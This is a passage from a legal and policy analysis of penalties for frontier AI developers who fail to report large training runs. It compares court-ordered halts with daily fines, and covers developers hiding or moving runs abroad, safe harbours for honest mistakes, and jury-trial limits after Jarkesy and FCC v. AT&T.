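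### Judges who won't grant the order

A more expensive halt is a stronger deterrent, but it is also harder to get. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court found that dust and vibration from a cement plant were harming its neighbors. The plant had cost more than $45 million, while the permanent damage to the neighbors came to $185,000. The court let the plant keep running if it paid the neighbors for that damage. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the judges replaced a property rule with a liability rule because the injunction was too expensive.

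An AI developer would ask for the same treatment. If a judge would grant a 15-day halt half the time but a 30-day halt only a quarter of the time, both requests have the same expected idle cost. Mine enforcement has a similar problem. *Mine Safety Penalty Structure and Enforcement Mechanisms of the Mine Act* (2014) argues that tougher sanctions have little effect if the commission that reviews them reverses the orders or reduces the penalties.

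Asking a court for an order to file before seeking a halt makes the halt easier to get later, but it weakens the deterrent against hiding a run. A developer could stay silent, wait to see whether anyone noticed, and file as soon as a court ordered it to. It would never face a halt, so the first term in the halt formula would hardly matter to it. Graduated halts can deter a developer from defying an order, but a fine is needed to deter it from hiding the run.

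A fine of $10,000 a day is much too low to deter unreported training. The fine should continue to apply for every day of unreported training, even if the developer files promptly once officials find it. A discount for developers that come forward on their own would give them a reason to do so before day 90. In the US House text of the AI Kill Switch Act, voluntary disclosure and good-faith efforts are among the factors that affect penalties.

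### Developers that hide or move their runs

The threat of a halt also makes secrecy more valuable. If the full cost of a halt is $421 million, a developer that cuts its chance of being halted from 20 percent to 5 percent saves about $63 million in expected losses. It could spend that much on dividing its cluster between buildings or training faster on more chips. Cutting the chance of the $61 million fine by the same 15 percentage points would save it only $9.2 million. Sousa notes a related objection to Becker's model, that higher fines encourage offenders to spend more on avoiding detection.

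A ban on using the model until the developer files a full report would reduce this incentive, because officials who found the run on day 200 could still stop the developer from profiting from it. But the developer could learn something useful from the run before then.

Moving a run abroad could also make it much harder to detect and inspect. If the statute covers foreign training, a fine against a company with American assets is easier to enforce than a halt in a foreign data center, because officials don't have to confirm that the chips have stopped.

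### Honest mistakes

The possibility of a halt could also frighten companies that intend to obey. If a careful developer thought there was a 2 percent chance that a filing error would lead to a 30-day halt costing $421 million, its expected loss would be $8.4 million per run. The company might spend millions on lawyers or keep useful models just below 10^26 operations, and neither would help officials learn more about dangerous models.

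Several existing systems limit this risk. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a trivial violation or technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. Thirty days is too long for a training run, since a developer that learned of an error on day 40 could wait until day 70 to fix it. Two or three days would be enough to correct an address. The provision also shouldn't protect a developer that filed nothing.

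American merger officials usually don't seek a fine for a company's first accidental failure to file if the company corrects it promptly. The mine-safety agency, MSHA, publishes the criteria it uses to identify a pattern of violations. Under its pattern-of-violations rule, an operator can propose a corrective program or ask for fast temporary relief from a closure order. An AI regulator could likewise publish a list of errors that would never justify a halt.

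The Philippines goes further than American merger law by closing businesses over inaccurate tax reports, though with safeguards. Tax officials can temporarily close a business that understates its taxable sales by 30 percent or more (Daily Tribune, 2026). In April 2026 they padlocked a Korean restaurant, Kaya Barbeque, under this program. They had first given it a five-day compliance notice, and it could reopen once it settled its taxes (Proud Bisaya Bai, 2026). One closure doesn't show how well the program deters other businesses, but the 30 percent minimum keeps small errors from leading to a closure.

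An AI law could set a similar minimum. For example, it could allow a halt only if the developer had filed no notice of the run or had understated its planned computation by at least 30 percent. A developer that planned 3.1×10^26 operations but reported 2.9×10^26 would face at most a fine.

### Jury trials for fines

Fines can require a jury trial, a procedural disadvantage that injunctions mostly avoid. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its own judges. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of lawsuits that English courts of law once heard, which include suits for penalties meant to punish. Injunctions come from the separate courts of equity, which historically sat without juries.

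The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains how a June 4, 2026 decision limited the effect of *Jarkesy*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined four mobile carriers a total of almost $200 million over their handling of customers' location data. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure 8–1 because a carrier could refuse to pay, and the Justice Department would then have to sue and prove the case to a jury. The jury would owe no deference to the FCC's findings. An agency may therefore announce a fine, as long as it can't collect before that trial.

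The FRONTIER Act should satisfy this rule because the Attorney General must go to court to collect either of its daily fines for reporting failures. The AI Kill Switch Act is less certain to satisfy it. That act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security "assess" penalties of up to $20 million a day after an agency hearing, but it doesn't specify how the government would collect them. If the Secretary could collect them without a jury trial, a company would have a strong argument against them under *Jarkesy*.

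The government might argue that failing to report an AI incident is a new kind of violation with no common-law equivalent. The Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies decide such cases without a jury under an exception for "public rights", but in *Jarkesy* it warned against reading that exception broadly. Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the FCC's procedure. New York has more freedom because the Seventh Amendment doesn't apply to state proceedings, though the state's constitution also protects jury trials.

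The need for a jury can delay a fine for years. News reports exposed the carriers' practices in 2018, the FCC issued its fines in 2024, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2026. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for the Justice Department to sue, and the Department might decide not to.

Delay makes a fine less threatening. If the developer in the example paid the $61 million fine three years later and could earn 10 percent a year on the money in the meantime, the fine would cost it about $46 million in present terms. At a 60 percent chance, the expected cost would fall from $36.6 million to $27.5 million, slightly below the $28.8 million for the halt when only idle costs are counted.

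If the government asks for a fine and a permanent injunction in the same suit, the jury normally decides any disputed facts common to both, such as whether the run passed 10^26 operations, before the judge rules on the injunction. But a judge can grant a preliminary injunction without waiting for the jury, so a developer could face a halt on day 43 and a trial over its fine two or three years later.
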